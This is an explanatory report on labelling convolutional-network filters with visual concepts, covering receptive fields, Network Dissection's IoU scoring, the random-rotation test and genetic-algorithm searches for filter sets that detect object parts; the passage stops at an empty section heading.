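# Matching groups of neurons to visual concepts by receptive-field overlap

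## Receptive fields, annotated regions and the two directions of a match

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from large numbers of labelled photographs to sort pictures into categories such as "tiger shark" or "kitchen". It processes the pixels through thousands of small computing units, often called neurons. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each unit responds to, so researchers who want to understand the network try to name its units. One common method uses photographs in which people have outlined things such as wheels, sky or dogs. Researchers run each photograph through the network, find the parts of the picture where a unit responds strongly, and check whether those parts coincide with the outlined areas. A unit whose responses fall mainly on wheels gets the label "wheel".

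In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues relied on crowd workers, who looked at the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit and named their common theme. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues used Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, to match units to concepts automatically.

A label of this kind can be wrong in two directions. A unit labelled "wheel" may fire on nearly every wheel but also on plates and clocks, or it may fire only on wheels but miss most of them. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) describes many cases as a Venn diagram in which the images that activate a unit overlap with the images that show the concept, but neither set contains the other.

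### Filters, activation maps and receptive fields

A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small window of learned weights. The network slides each window across the image. At each position, it multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds the products, and many networks then set negative sums to zero. The resulting grid of numbers, one for each position, is the filter's activation map. Because the weights are the same at every position, a high number in the map means that the same learned pattern appears at that position.

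AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that much of this research studies, has 96 filters in its first layer. Each filter is 11 pixels wide and high and moves four pixels at a time (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters, whose maps measure only 13 by 13. Papers also call a filter a unit, a channel or a neuron. AlexNet ends in dense layers, where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer and produces one number per image instead of a map.

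The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can influence it. (Neuroscientists also use the term for a neuron's preferred stimulus, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out; the spatial meaning is the one that matters for matching.) In the first layer the receptive field is just the window. Filters higher up slide over the activation maps of the layer below, so the field widens with every layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

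r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

where the sum runs over the layers, k_l is the window width in layer l, and each s is a stride, the number of positions a window moves at a time. Three 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels, an example that *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) also uses. Larger strides speed up the growth. In AlexNet a pooling step follows the first layer and keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood. Since neighbouring positions there lie four pixels apart, the step adds 2 × 4 pixels and brings the field from 11 to 19. By the last pooling layer, pool5, the field is 195 pixels wide, most of the picture. For ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, Araujo and colleagues computed 483 pixels, which is more than the whole of a standard input image.

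A late activation carries information about place because pixels near the centre of that square have many more routes to it than pixels at the edge. In the earlier example of three stacked 3×3 layers, the seven pixels along one dimension have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved under simplifying assumptions that influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The width of this effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical width grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective field fills a smaller share of the theoretical one in deeper networks.

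Measurements on trained networks agree, although the figures depend on the method. Luo and colleagues measured gradients, which show how much a small change in each pixel changes the output. In a street-scene network with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly by covering small patches of an image one at a time, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recording how much covering each patch changed a unit's activation. For pool5 units in a scene classifier built like AlexNet, the region that mattered averaged 72 pixels on a side, about a seventh of the area of the theoretical 195-pixel field.

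### Laying a mask over an annotated region

An annotated region is the set of pixels, or the box, that people have marked as showing a concept. A 13×13 activation map is too coarse to compare with it directly, so Bau and colleagues enlarge the map to image size, placing each value at the centre of its receptive field and interpolating between them. They then apply a threshold, set separately for each filter so that only its strongest 0.5% of activations pass. The result is the activation mask, a black-and-white image of where the filter counts as active. Fong and Vedaldi apply the threshold before enlarging the map.

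The mask is much smaller than the receptive field. Neighbouring positions in conv5 are 16 pixels apart, so in Bau and colleagues' procedure an isolated strong activation produces a spot less than 32 pixels across, while its theoretical field is 163 pixels wide. Drawing the spot at the centre of the field is a guess that the cause of the activation lies there. This guess is reasonable on average because the effective field is bell-shaped, but it can be wrong for a particular filter.

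In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) began with the receptive field as a box around each local peak in a filter's activation map. The box rarely fitted the part. It was square, while legs are long, it was far too big for ears, and sometimes the part lay towards its lower edge. So they trained a correction for each pair of filter and part, which shifts and resizes the box, and they counted a detection as correct if the corrected box overlapped an annotated one well enough. They argue that a filter which fires at the same relative position on many instances of a part should be called a part detector, even if its receptive field does not fit the part closely. That is fair, but the test is generous because the correction supplies some of the fit.

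### Four numbers from one table

Every case is in both the mask and the annotation, only the mask, only the annotation, or neither. A case can be a pixel, as in most work on masks, or a whole image, as in work on dense layers. Suppose an image is a grid of 100 cells and the concept covers 20 of them. Filter A is active on 10 cells, and 8 of those lie in the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
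|---|---|---|
| Filter A active | 8 (hits) | 2 (false alarms) |
| Filter A silent | 12 (misses) | 78 (correct rejections) |

The hit rate is the share of concept cells on which the filter is active (8 of 20, or 40%). The false-alarm rate is the share of the other cells on which it is active (2 of 80, or 2.5%). The positive predictive value is the share of the filter's active cells that show the concept (8 of 10, or 80%). Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of active cells that show the concept divided by the number of cells that are active, show the concept, or both (8 / (8 + 2 + 12), or 0.36).

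Filter A thus looks good by positive predictive value and poor by hit rate. The concept is probably present when the filter fires, but the filter probably does not fire when the concept is present. A one-way measure reports only one of these two scores.

IoU counts both kinds of error, and it can never exceed either the hit rate H or the positive predictive value P, since 1/IoU = 1/H + 1/P − 1. A high IoU therefore guarantees that both are high, but you can't tell from a middling one which of them is low. For example, a filter that covers all 20 concept cells and 35 others has a hit rate of 100% and a positive predictive value of 36%. Its IoU is 20/55, or 0.36, the same as filter A's.

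Bau and colleagues compute IoU over a whole image collection by adding up the shared areas across images and dividing by the sum of the unions. Images in which the concept fills much of the frame therefore count more than images in which it is small. Recent papers such as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) still use IoU.

The false-alarm rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both depend on how often a neuron fires without the concept. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without the concept on which the neuron fires, while the positive predictive value is the share of images on which the neuron fires that contain the concept. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports a dense-layer neuron labeled "field" with a hit rate of 93.75%, above the study's 80% threshold for confirming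 a label, but the neuron also fires on 74.96% of images without the label.

How often such a neuron is wrong when it fires also depends on how common the concept is, which at least one paper overlooks. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, found that a "buffet" neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without a buffet. They conclude that a detection at that level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but this does not follow. If 10 images in 1,000 show a buffet, the neuron would falsely detect one in about 123 of the other 990. Even if it also detected all ten buffets, more than nine in ten of its detections would be wrong. The 12.4% is a valid and useful false-alarm rate, but working out the positive predictive value also requires knowing how common buffets are.

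### Three ways to read a set of filters

Filter B is active on 12 cells of the grid, 7 of them in the concept. A and B are both active on 3 of the concept cells and on no cells outside the concept. Scoring A and B as a pair requires a rule for when the pair counts as active.

| | Active cells | In the concept | Hit rate | Positive predictive value | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 8 | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
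| B alone | 12 | 7 | 35% | 58% | 0.28 |
| A or B | 19 | 12 | 60% | 63% | 0.44 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 15% | 100% | 0.15 |

If only one member has to fire, the pair detects more of the concept than either filter alone and has the best IoU in the table, but it also produces more false alarms. If all members must fire, the pair produces no false alarms on this grid but misses 17 of the 20 concept cells. For every set of filters, adding a member can never lower the hit rate or the false-alarm rate under the "any" rule, and can never raise them under the "all" rule. The effect on positive predictive value and IoU depends on the particular filters.

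Both rules appear in the literature. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treat a set's detections as the union of its members' detections, reasoning that one filter often cannot cover all the ways a part may look. *NeurFlow* (2025) also takes a union, but of meanings. It defines a neuron group's concept as everything in the clusters of similar features that its members share.

Dalal and colleagues require all neurons in a group to fire at once, and their figures for "skyscraper" follow the same pattern as the grid. One neuron alone was active on 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of other images. Requiring two more neurons to be active lowered these rates to 95.4% and 29.1%, and adding a fourth lowered them to 80.6% and 13.1%. The second and third neurons together cut false alarms by nearly half while reducing the hit rate by four points, whereas the fourth reduced the hit rate by almost fifteen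 points.

The third possibility is a weighted sum. Each active filter adds its weight to a total at each position, and the set counts as active where the total passes a threshold. If A and B each have a weight of 1, a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to "A or B" and a threshold of 1.5 is equivalent to "A and B". If A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, a threshold of 1.5 is equivalent to A alone. Weights can also be negative, so that activity in one filter counts as evidence against the concept.

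Fong and Vedaldi learn such weights from annotated images. Their formula for the mask is

M = σ( Σ w_k · [A_k > T_k] )

where the bracket is 1 if filter k's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They cut M at one half, which is the same as asking whether the weighted sum is above zero. A single filter is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. Since the formula has no constant term, it is less flexible than the points example: two filters can form "A or B" or "A but not B", but no choice of weights yields "A and B".

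A statement that five filters together detect wheels is incomplete without a rule for combining them. Depending on the rule, the same five filters could mark many regions as wheels or very few.

### "Recall" and "precision"

Most papers call these quantities "recall" and "precision", terms from the study of search engines, but they disagree on which is which. The definitions depend on which side is treated as the truth and which as the prediction. If the annotation is the truth and the filter predicts it, recall is the share of concept cases that the filter catches. If the filter's activity is the truth and the label predicts it, recall is the share of active cases that the label covers, which is precision under the first convention. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the second convention because they treat a label as an attempt to predict the neuron.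 They acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary and has led to conflicting definitions.

| | Word for the hit rate | Word for the positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | none | precision |
| Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Gale and colleagues | recall, hit rate or sensitivity | precision |
| Dalal and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | precision | recall |

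For filter A on the grid, Gale and colleagues would therefore report a recall of 40%, and Oikarinen and colleagues a recall of 80%. Recall alone can make a label look better than it is, in Dalal's paper because the neuron may fire on much else, and in Oikarinen's because the neuron may ignore most instances of the concept. "Hit rate" and "positive predictive value" do not depend on the choice of truth, so this report uses them from here on instead of "recall" and "precision".

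## The view that single filters detect concepts

The simplest interpretation of a match is that one filter detects one concept, so a network contains a lamp filter, a dog filter and so on. Most of the case for this view comes from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group found filters that match objects in networks whose training labels never named those objects. It also found that most of the matches disappear when random mixtures of filters replace the individual filters, which suggests that individual filters are special.

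### Objects in a network trained on places

Zhou and colleagues compared two networks of the same design. One had learned to sort 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, into 1,000 kinds of object. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and bookstores. The places network is the better test because a label such as "bedroom" doesn't indicate whether the photograph contains a bed, or where it is. If the network has a bed filter, the filter probably developed because beds help to identify bedrooms.

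Objects affect how this network classifies scenes. Zhou and colleagues took correctly classified photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They deleted the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least, until the network misclassified the photograph. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookstores, the bookcase remained 96% of the time.

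To find out what each filter responds to, they searched 200,000 images for the ones that activated it most. They ran their patch-covering test on these images with 11-by-11-pixel patches, centred each result on the filter's strongest response, and averaged the results. This gave them an estimate of the filter's effective receptive field, which they used to cut out the region behind each strong activation.

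Zhou and colleagues recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them these regions in each filter's top 60 images. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Each batch also contained three images with strongly negative scores for the filter, which workers had to reject before they could submit. A filter's score was the share of images that fitted its theme. About 60% of the filters in each layer met the researchers' threshold of 75%.

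The places network had more object filters than the network trained on object labels. In pool5, its last pooling layer, 15 of the 256 filters responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The number of filters per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it is the best clue to the kind of place. This difference is good evidence that training produces filters for the objects the task requires, not simply for common ones.

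The 75% threshold is a weaker test because it applies to positive predictive value, and only for a filter's strongest responses. Workers never saw the lamps that a lamp filter had missed, and there were probably many, since each of the six lamp filters responded most to a particular type of lamp. Zhou and colleagues also ran the object filters on a database of 8,220 fully annotated scenes, where missed objects count against a filter, and report that many performed very well. But 115 of the 256 filters in pool5 did not detect objects, and the researchers could not rule out that the network combines its objects with textures or parts.

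### Network Dissection step by step

Asking people about every filter is expensive when a network has thousands. Network Dissection instead uses a fixed collection of annotated images. Bau and colleagues built this collection, Broden, from five earlier ones: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. A program added a colour name to every pixel.

| Kind of concept | Labels | Average number of images per label |
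|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The rows add up to 1,376 and not to Broden's 1,197 concepts, presumably because some words appear under more than one kind.

Bau and colleagues merged the collections by combining synonyms and ignoring words for position. A black pixel originally labeled "left front cat leg" therefore counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". They dropped every label with fewer than ten images. Most annotations follow the outline of the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

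The procedure begins by running every Broden image through the network and recording each filter's activations. The threshold T_k for filter k is the value for which

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

where a_k is the filter's activation at a random position in a random image. AlexNet's conv5 has 169 positions per image, so on average less than one position per image passes. Every filter passes its own threshold equally often, even one whose activations are weak everywhere or follow no pattern that people could name.

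*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, explains that the threshold is strict in order to expose each filter's most specific preference. With a looser threshold, a filter that prefers paintings and another that prefers horses both match "brown" best.

Enlarging the activation map and applying the threshold gives the activation mask M_k(x) for image x. If L_c(x) is the region that people have annotated with concept c, the score is

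IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the bars count pixels and both sums run over images. Only images with at least one label of the same kind as c enter the sums. For "metal", these are the images in which people labelled materials. The restriction is sensible, because a picture that nobody checked for materials cannot show whether a metal filter was right. It also means that the filter's false alarms in all other pictures cost it nothing.

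Each filter then receives the label with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues call the filter a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04, which is low enough to admit filters that make many errors. They report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. They score a whole layer by its unique detectors, the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so fifteen filters that detect buildings add one to the count.

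The best matches are well above the cut-off but far from perfect overlap. Among networks trained to classify places, Bau and colleagues found a train filter with an IoU of 0.293 and a dog filter with an IoU of 0.216, both in ResNet-152. In VGG-16, a shallower network, the best house filter had an IoU of 0.070.

### How people judged the labels

To check the method, Bau and colleagues returned to Mechanical Turk. Raters saw 15 images with the regions that most activated a filter, together with a word or phrase, and answered yes or no to whether it described most of them. Some phrases were human descriptions from the earlier study and others were the method's labels, but raters did not know which were which. In conv5 of the places AlexNet, they accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the method's labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%.

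Zhou and colleagues, in the longer account, break down the conv5 results by kind of concept.

| Kind of concept | Filters | Human description accepted | Method's label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |

The method does reasonably well on objects and scenes, which matter most to the view that filters detect concepts, and badly on textures. Some failures come from the choice of word. People called one fourth-layer filter "windows", but the method labelled it "chequered". They called another "horizontal lines", but the method labelled it "crosswalk".

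The 71% figure makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, it covers only the 194 of 256 conv5 filters for which people had already agreed on a valid description, so the method's accepted labels number about 138, or just over half of the layer. Second, the raters, like the workers in 2014, saw only the strongest activations. They could therefore accept a label even if the filter doesn't respond to most instances of the concept, or responds only a little less strongly to something else.

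### Which networks have detectors

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects and parts become more common in conv5. Bau and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of different networks. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on places produced more of them than training on ImageNet.

The comparison between designs partly reflects how many filters each network has. ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters, eight times as many as AlexNet's, so it has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues concede that the count may favour large networks, and when they divide it by the number of filters, VGG comes first. Width also has an effect within a single design. Bau and colleagues tripled the filters in AlexNet's conv5 to 768 and replaced the network's dense layers with an averaging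 step. Accuracy barely changed, but many more unique detectors appeared. Increasing the number of filters to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more.

The training task matters more for the argument. Some networks learn without human labels by solving puzzles made from the images themselves, such as restoring missing colours or reordering shuffled pieces. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contains no colour. A network that learned to match pictures with sounds had detectors for cars and heads. Bau and colleagues suggest that filters come to represent the concepts that a task requires, an explanation that the correlation of 0.84 also supports.

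Retraining experiments also support this view. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on places, a filter for white dogs turned into a waterfall filter, and two other dog filters turned into filters for horses and cows, animals that appear in pastures and corrals. A little over half of the conv5 filters kept their labels.

Perhaps the most persuasive example is a filter that matched airplanes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 that had learned to recognise 365 kinds of place. They used a looser threshold of 1%, and a computer program rather than human annotators outlined 1,825 concepts. The 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane", and pictures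 of these places do not always contain an airplane. Yet one filter, unit 150, matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09.

They then tested this filter on ImageNet, whose pictures the network had not trained on. A single threshold on the filter's peak activation separated the two airplane classes from the other object classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it. Because it counts both misses and false alarms, it is better evidence than judgements of top images. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so most of the pictures above the threshold probably show something else, as with the "buffet" neuron.

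Matching filters also develop in networks that generate pictures, with no labels of any kind. Bau, Zhu and their co-authors found a window filter in a network that produces images of kitchens. A threshold on its activation predicts whether the finished picture will contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy. Yet the network often draws windows while this filter is inactive, and the researchers suspect that other filters can produce them as well. (They also switched filters off to see what the networks do without them, which is a separate test from matching.)

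### The rotation test

All these matches could exist even if single filters were not special. The 256 activations at any position in conv5 define a point in a space with one axis for each filter. Every other direction in the space corresponds to a weighted sum of filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random weighted sums look just as meaningful as single filters. If they were right, researchers would find concepts in almost any direction, including along the filters' own axes.

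Bau and colleagues treat this as the default hypothesis. Their alternative is that few directions match concepts, and that training tends to align those directions with individual filters. They rotated the axes at random to decide between the two hypotheses.

Suppose filter a responds to wheels and filter b to sky. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first new axis responds to both wheels and sky, so neither label fits it well. The second still responds to sky but gives negative values for wheels. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers a and b. In conv5, each new axis mixes all 256 filters, and one concept is much less likely to dominate the mixture.

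Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to conv5 of the AlexNet trained on places and repeated the matching procedure. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number of unique detectors fell further as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. Both had far fewer detectors after rotation, and the places network, which started with more, lost more.

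The rotation leaves the layer just as useful for classification. If the network is g(f(x)), where f is everything up to conv5 and g is the rest, then after a rotation Q the later layers receive r = Qf(x). A network that first applies the reverse rotation, g(Qᵀr), gives exactly the same answers as the original. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could cope with rotated input by freezing an AlexNet up to pool5, rotating the output and training new dense layers on it. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

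Bau and colleagues think individual filters are special because, for every network whose filters match concepts, there is an equally accurate one whose filters mostly do not. Accuracy alone can't explain the matches, so something else about training must favour the filters' own axes. Training does not always favour them equally, though. Adding batch normalization, a standard step that rescales each filter's activations during training, left AlexNet's accuracy about the same (50.5% against 50.0%) but cut the number of detectors considerably. The researchers guess that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate while the network learns.

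In MIT News' *Peering into neural networks*, Bau says that networks are "trying to approximate getting a grandmother neuron", neuroscientists' name for a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother. His later doctoral thesis (Bau, 2021) is more cautious. In it, he describes neuroscientists' dispute over whether perception depends on a few specific neurons or on patterns across large populations, and suggests that the truth may lie closest to a sparse code, in which a small number of neurons fire together for each thing perceived. On that account, studying single neurons is informative even if none of them represents anything alone.

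The sparse code fits the evidence better. The rotation test compares single filters with random mixtures of filters, which are a weak baseline. It refutes the idea that every direction is as good as a filter, but a mixture chosen to fit wheels might still beat the best wheel filter. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports both comparisons for 12 language models. Single units matched linguistic features better than randomly rotated axes did, but worse than axes rotated for the best fit.

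Other work supports the narrower claim that the filters' own axes are not arbitrary. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares convolutional networks trained from different random starting weights, measuring how well their individual filters correspond while gradually rotating the axes. The networks had converged on similar, though not identical, filters in both early and late layers. One proposed reason is that the network sets negative values to zero separately for each filter, so what it can do with the filters' axes differs from what it can do with any other direction. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests whether axes of this kind improve performance for that reason. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that sufficiently hard tasks force networks towards the same axes.

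None of this confirms any particular label. De Varda and colleagues point out that whether an axis recurs across networks is a separate question from whether it corresponds to something people can name. The same filter could appear in every network and respond to several unrelated things in each.

### What the authors concede

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are in Broden. Zhou and colleagues point out that a filter might detect the corner of a room, for example, which has no label there. A filter for the legs of wooden stools would also do badly, because it would cover too little of each chair to score well on "chair". The method may therefore undercount the filters that respond to something specific.

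Labeling a filter with a single concept can also oversimplify what it responds to. A filter may exceed the IoU cut-off for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring one. In GoogLeNet, their second-best dog filter has an IoU of 0.152 with dogs but also responds to horses, and one of their two best airplane filters also responds to white ellipsoids. They describe such filters as generalizing a concept, which is charitable when the label is just "dog". Critics of concept labels start from cases like these.

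On the project's website, Bau and colleagues call the observations "just a hint" and accept that nobody yet fully understands what interpretable filters reveal about how a network separates one factor from another. The longer account adds that the method scores filters one at a time, so it will not identify a group of filters that represent a concept only together.

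## The view that sets of filters detect concepts: choosing filters that jointly cover an object part

The first evidence that several filters can represent a concept together dates from the same time as the evidence for single-filter detectors. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) objected to judging a filter only by the images that activate it most. They argued that a true cat filter would fire strongly on all cats and nothing else. They scored AlexNet's 256 conv5 filters on 20 kinds of object and found filters that came close to this standard for only a few, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats.

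They also counted how many filters a simple classifier needed to reach 90% of its performance with all 256. It needed 15 for people and 20 for cats, but 100 for cows and for sofas. *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015) looked for object parts in clusters of activity across many filters. Most parts had a cluster that detected them fairly well, but there were at least four times as many clusters as parts, so most clusters remained unexplained.

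Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether a network contains a set of filters whose detections together cover an object part that people have marked, such as a wheel, head or leg. Their annotations came from PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs with outlined parts for 16 kinds of object. They merged labels such as "front-left wheel" and "back-left wheel" and dropped tiny and rare parts, which left 105. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then to detect objects in photographs.

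### From activation peaks to part detections

The network receives one object at a time, cropped from its photograph and stretched to a fixed size. Every local peak in a filter's activation map becomes a detection, scored by the peak's height. There is no threshold, so weak peaks also count, but they rank low.

A regressor, here a linear formula, adjusts the peak's receptive field to fit the part. Its eleven inputs are the two coordinates of the field's centre and the nine activations in the 3×3 neighbourhood of the peak. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues train it on peaks whose field centre lies inside an annotated box, giving stronger peaks more weight.

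A detection is correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.4 with an annotated box for the part. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by 60% of each box's area just pass, with an IoU of 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. Unlike in Network Dissection, IoU here only determines whether a single box is a hit or a false alarm.

### How average precision scores a set

The study scores each filter by its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. To compute it, one ranks all the filter's detections from strongest to weakest. At each detection that finds another annotated instance of the part, one records the fraction of detections so far that are correct. Average precision is roughly the mean of these fractions, with a zero for each instance that the filter never finds.

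Suppose the photographs contain four wheels. Filter A makes two detections, both correct, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 50%. Filter B finds the other two wheels but also produces eight false alarms. If two false alarms come before each correct detection in the combined ranking, precision is one third at every wheel. Adding B then raises recall from 50% to 100% but lowers average precision from 50% to 33%. If all eight false alarms ranked below the four wheels, average precision would be 100%. False alarms therefore lower a set's average precision only if they score higher than some of the correct detections.

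Taking the union of the filters' detections suits a part that varies in appearance, because one filter might detect small wheels and another large ones. But in a union, one filter's output can't reinforce or cancel another filter's detection, as it could in a weighted sum.

### Searching for the best set

A set of conv5 filters is a string of 256 ones and zeros, z, in which a one means that the filter belongs to the set. The search looks for

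z* = argmax AP( ∪ det_i )

where the union covers the detections of every filter i with z_i = 1. There are more than 10^77 such strings, far too many to try. The researchers use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 200 random strings of about five filters each. In each generation it computes every string's average precision, favours the best strings as parents, splices pairs of them together and changes some entries at random. It stops after 100 generations, having scored about 20,000 sets.

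The genetic algorithm finds better sets than picking the filters with the best individual scores. For conv5, its sets had a mean average precision of 24.2 across the 105 parts. Sets of the same size made from the top individual filters reached 18.8, no better than the single best filter at 19.0. The top filters for a part such as a wheel tend to detect the same wheels, so combining them adds false alarms but few new detections. Of the filters the genetic algorithm chose, 57% were not among the top individual filters. Using all 256 filters did very badly.

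So nothing in the genetic algorithm favors keeping two filters that detect the same wheels, whereas *NeurFlow* would group them.

The chosen sets are not unique, however. Gonzalez-Garcia's doctoral thesis, *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection* (2017), describes running the search for car wheels ten times from different starting points. Average precision was almost identical each time, with a mean of 39.42 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The sets averaged 16 filters, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so at least some runs ended with different sets. He takes this as a sign that the search is stable, which is true of the score. But because several sets detect wheels equally well, no single set can be called *the* car-wheel filters in this network.

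### Which parts emerge

The gain from using sets varies widely. These figures are from the first version of the study, which counted 123 parts:

| Part | Best conv1 filter | Best conv5 filter | Best conv5 set | Filters in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Cow's head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
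| Aeroplane body | 17.7 | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Horse's torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 | 25 |
| Horse's ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |

One filter detects people's heads as well as any set the search found. Sets improve detection of cows' heads and aeroplane bodies by about 17 points, but neither single filters nor sets detect horses' ears well. The conv5 sets averaged 18 filters.

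Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as emerging if its best set of conv5 filters has an average precision above 30, a threshold they call generous. Of the 105 parts, 34 meet it. If they ignore false alarms and require only that the set find more than half of the part's instances, the number rises to 71. So for many parts, there is a set that finds most instances but also fires on much else.

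Large parts emerge more often than small ones. The correlation between a part's average size and its average precision is 0.7. The exceptions are small parts that help identify the object, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads. To measure how much a part helps, the researchers blacked it out and recorded how far the network's score for the object fell. This drop also correlates with average precision (0.65), but it correlates more strongly with size (0.87), so it is hard to tell whether size or usefulness for identifying the object explains which parts emerge.

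### Layers, networks and training tasks

The advantage of a set over the best single filter grows in later layers, from 0.6 points in conv1 to 3.3 in conv4 and 5.2 in conv5. The researchers conclude that later layers have more filters dedicated to particular objects and parts.

They also repeated the search on other networks. The table gives mean average precision for the best sets in the last convolutional layer.

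| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, then object detection | 26.1 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet, then object detection | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet only | 23.2 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet only | 22.1 |
| AlexNet | Object detection only | 18.2 |
| AlexNet | Places | 18.1 |

Depth alone does not help, since VGG-16 trails AlexNet when both are trained only on ImageNet. The places network also scores low, although Zhou and colleagues found that such a network had more object detectors than one trained on ImageNet. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that networks learn parts to the extent that their task requires. The two results are compatible, because classifying bedrooms requires detecting beds but depends less on detecting their legs. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the places network, which was trained on photographs of whole scenes but tested on cropped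 objects. Many of those objects were also in the object-detection networks' training data.

All these networks are about a decade old, and many current vision models are transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) points out that the standard transformer design has no mechanism for grouping patches into parts. The paper adds one and reports a gain of 12 points of mean IoU over earlier methods. The figure of 34 parts in 105 was found for AlexNet, so it can't be assumed to hold for vision networks in general.

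### What people saw in the same filters

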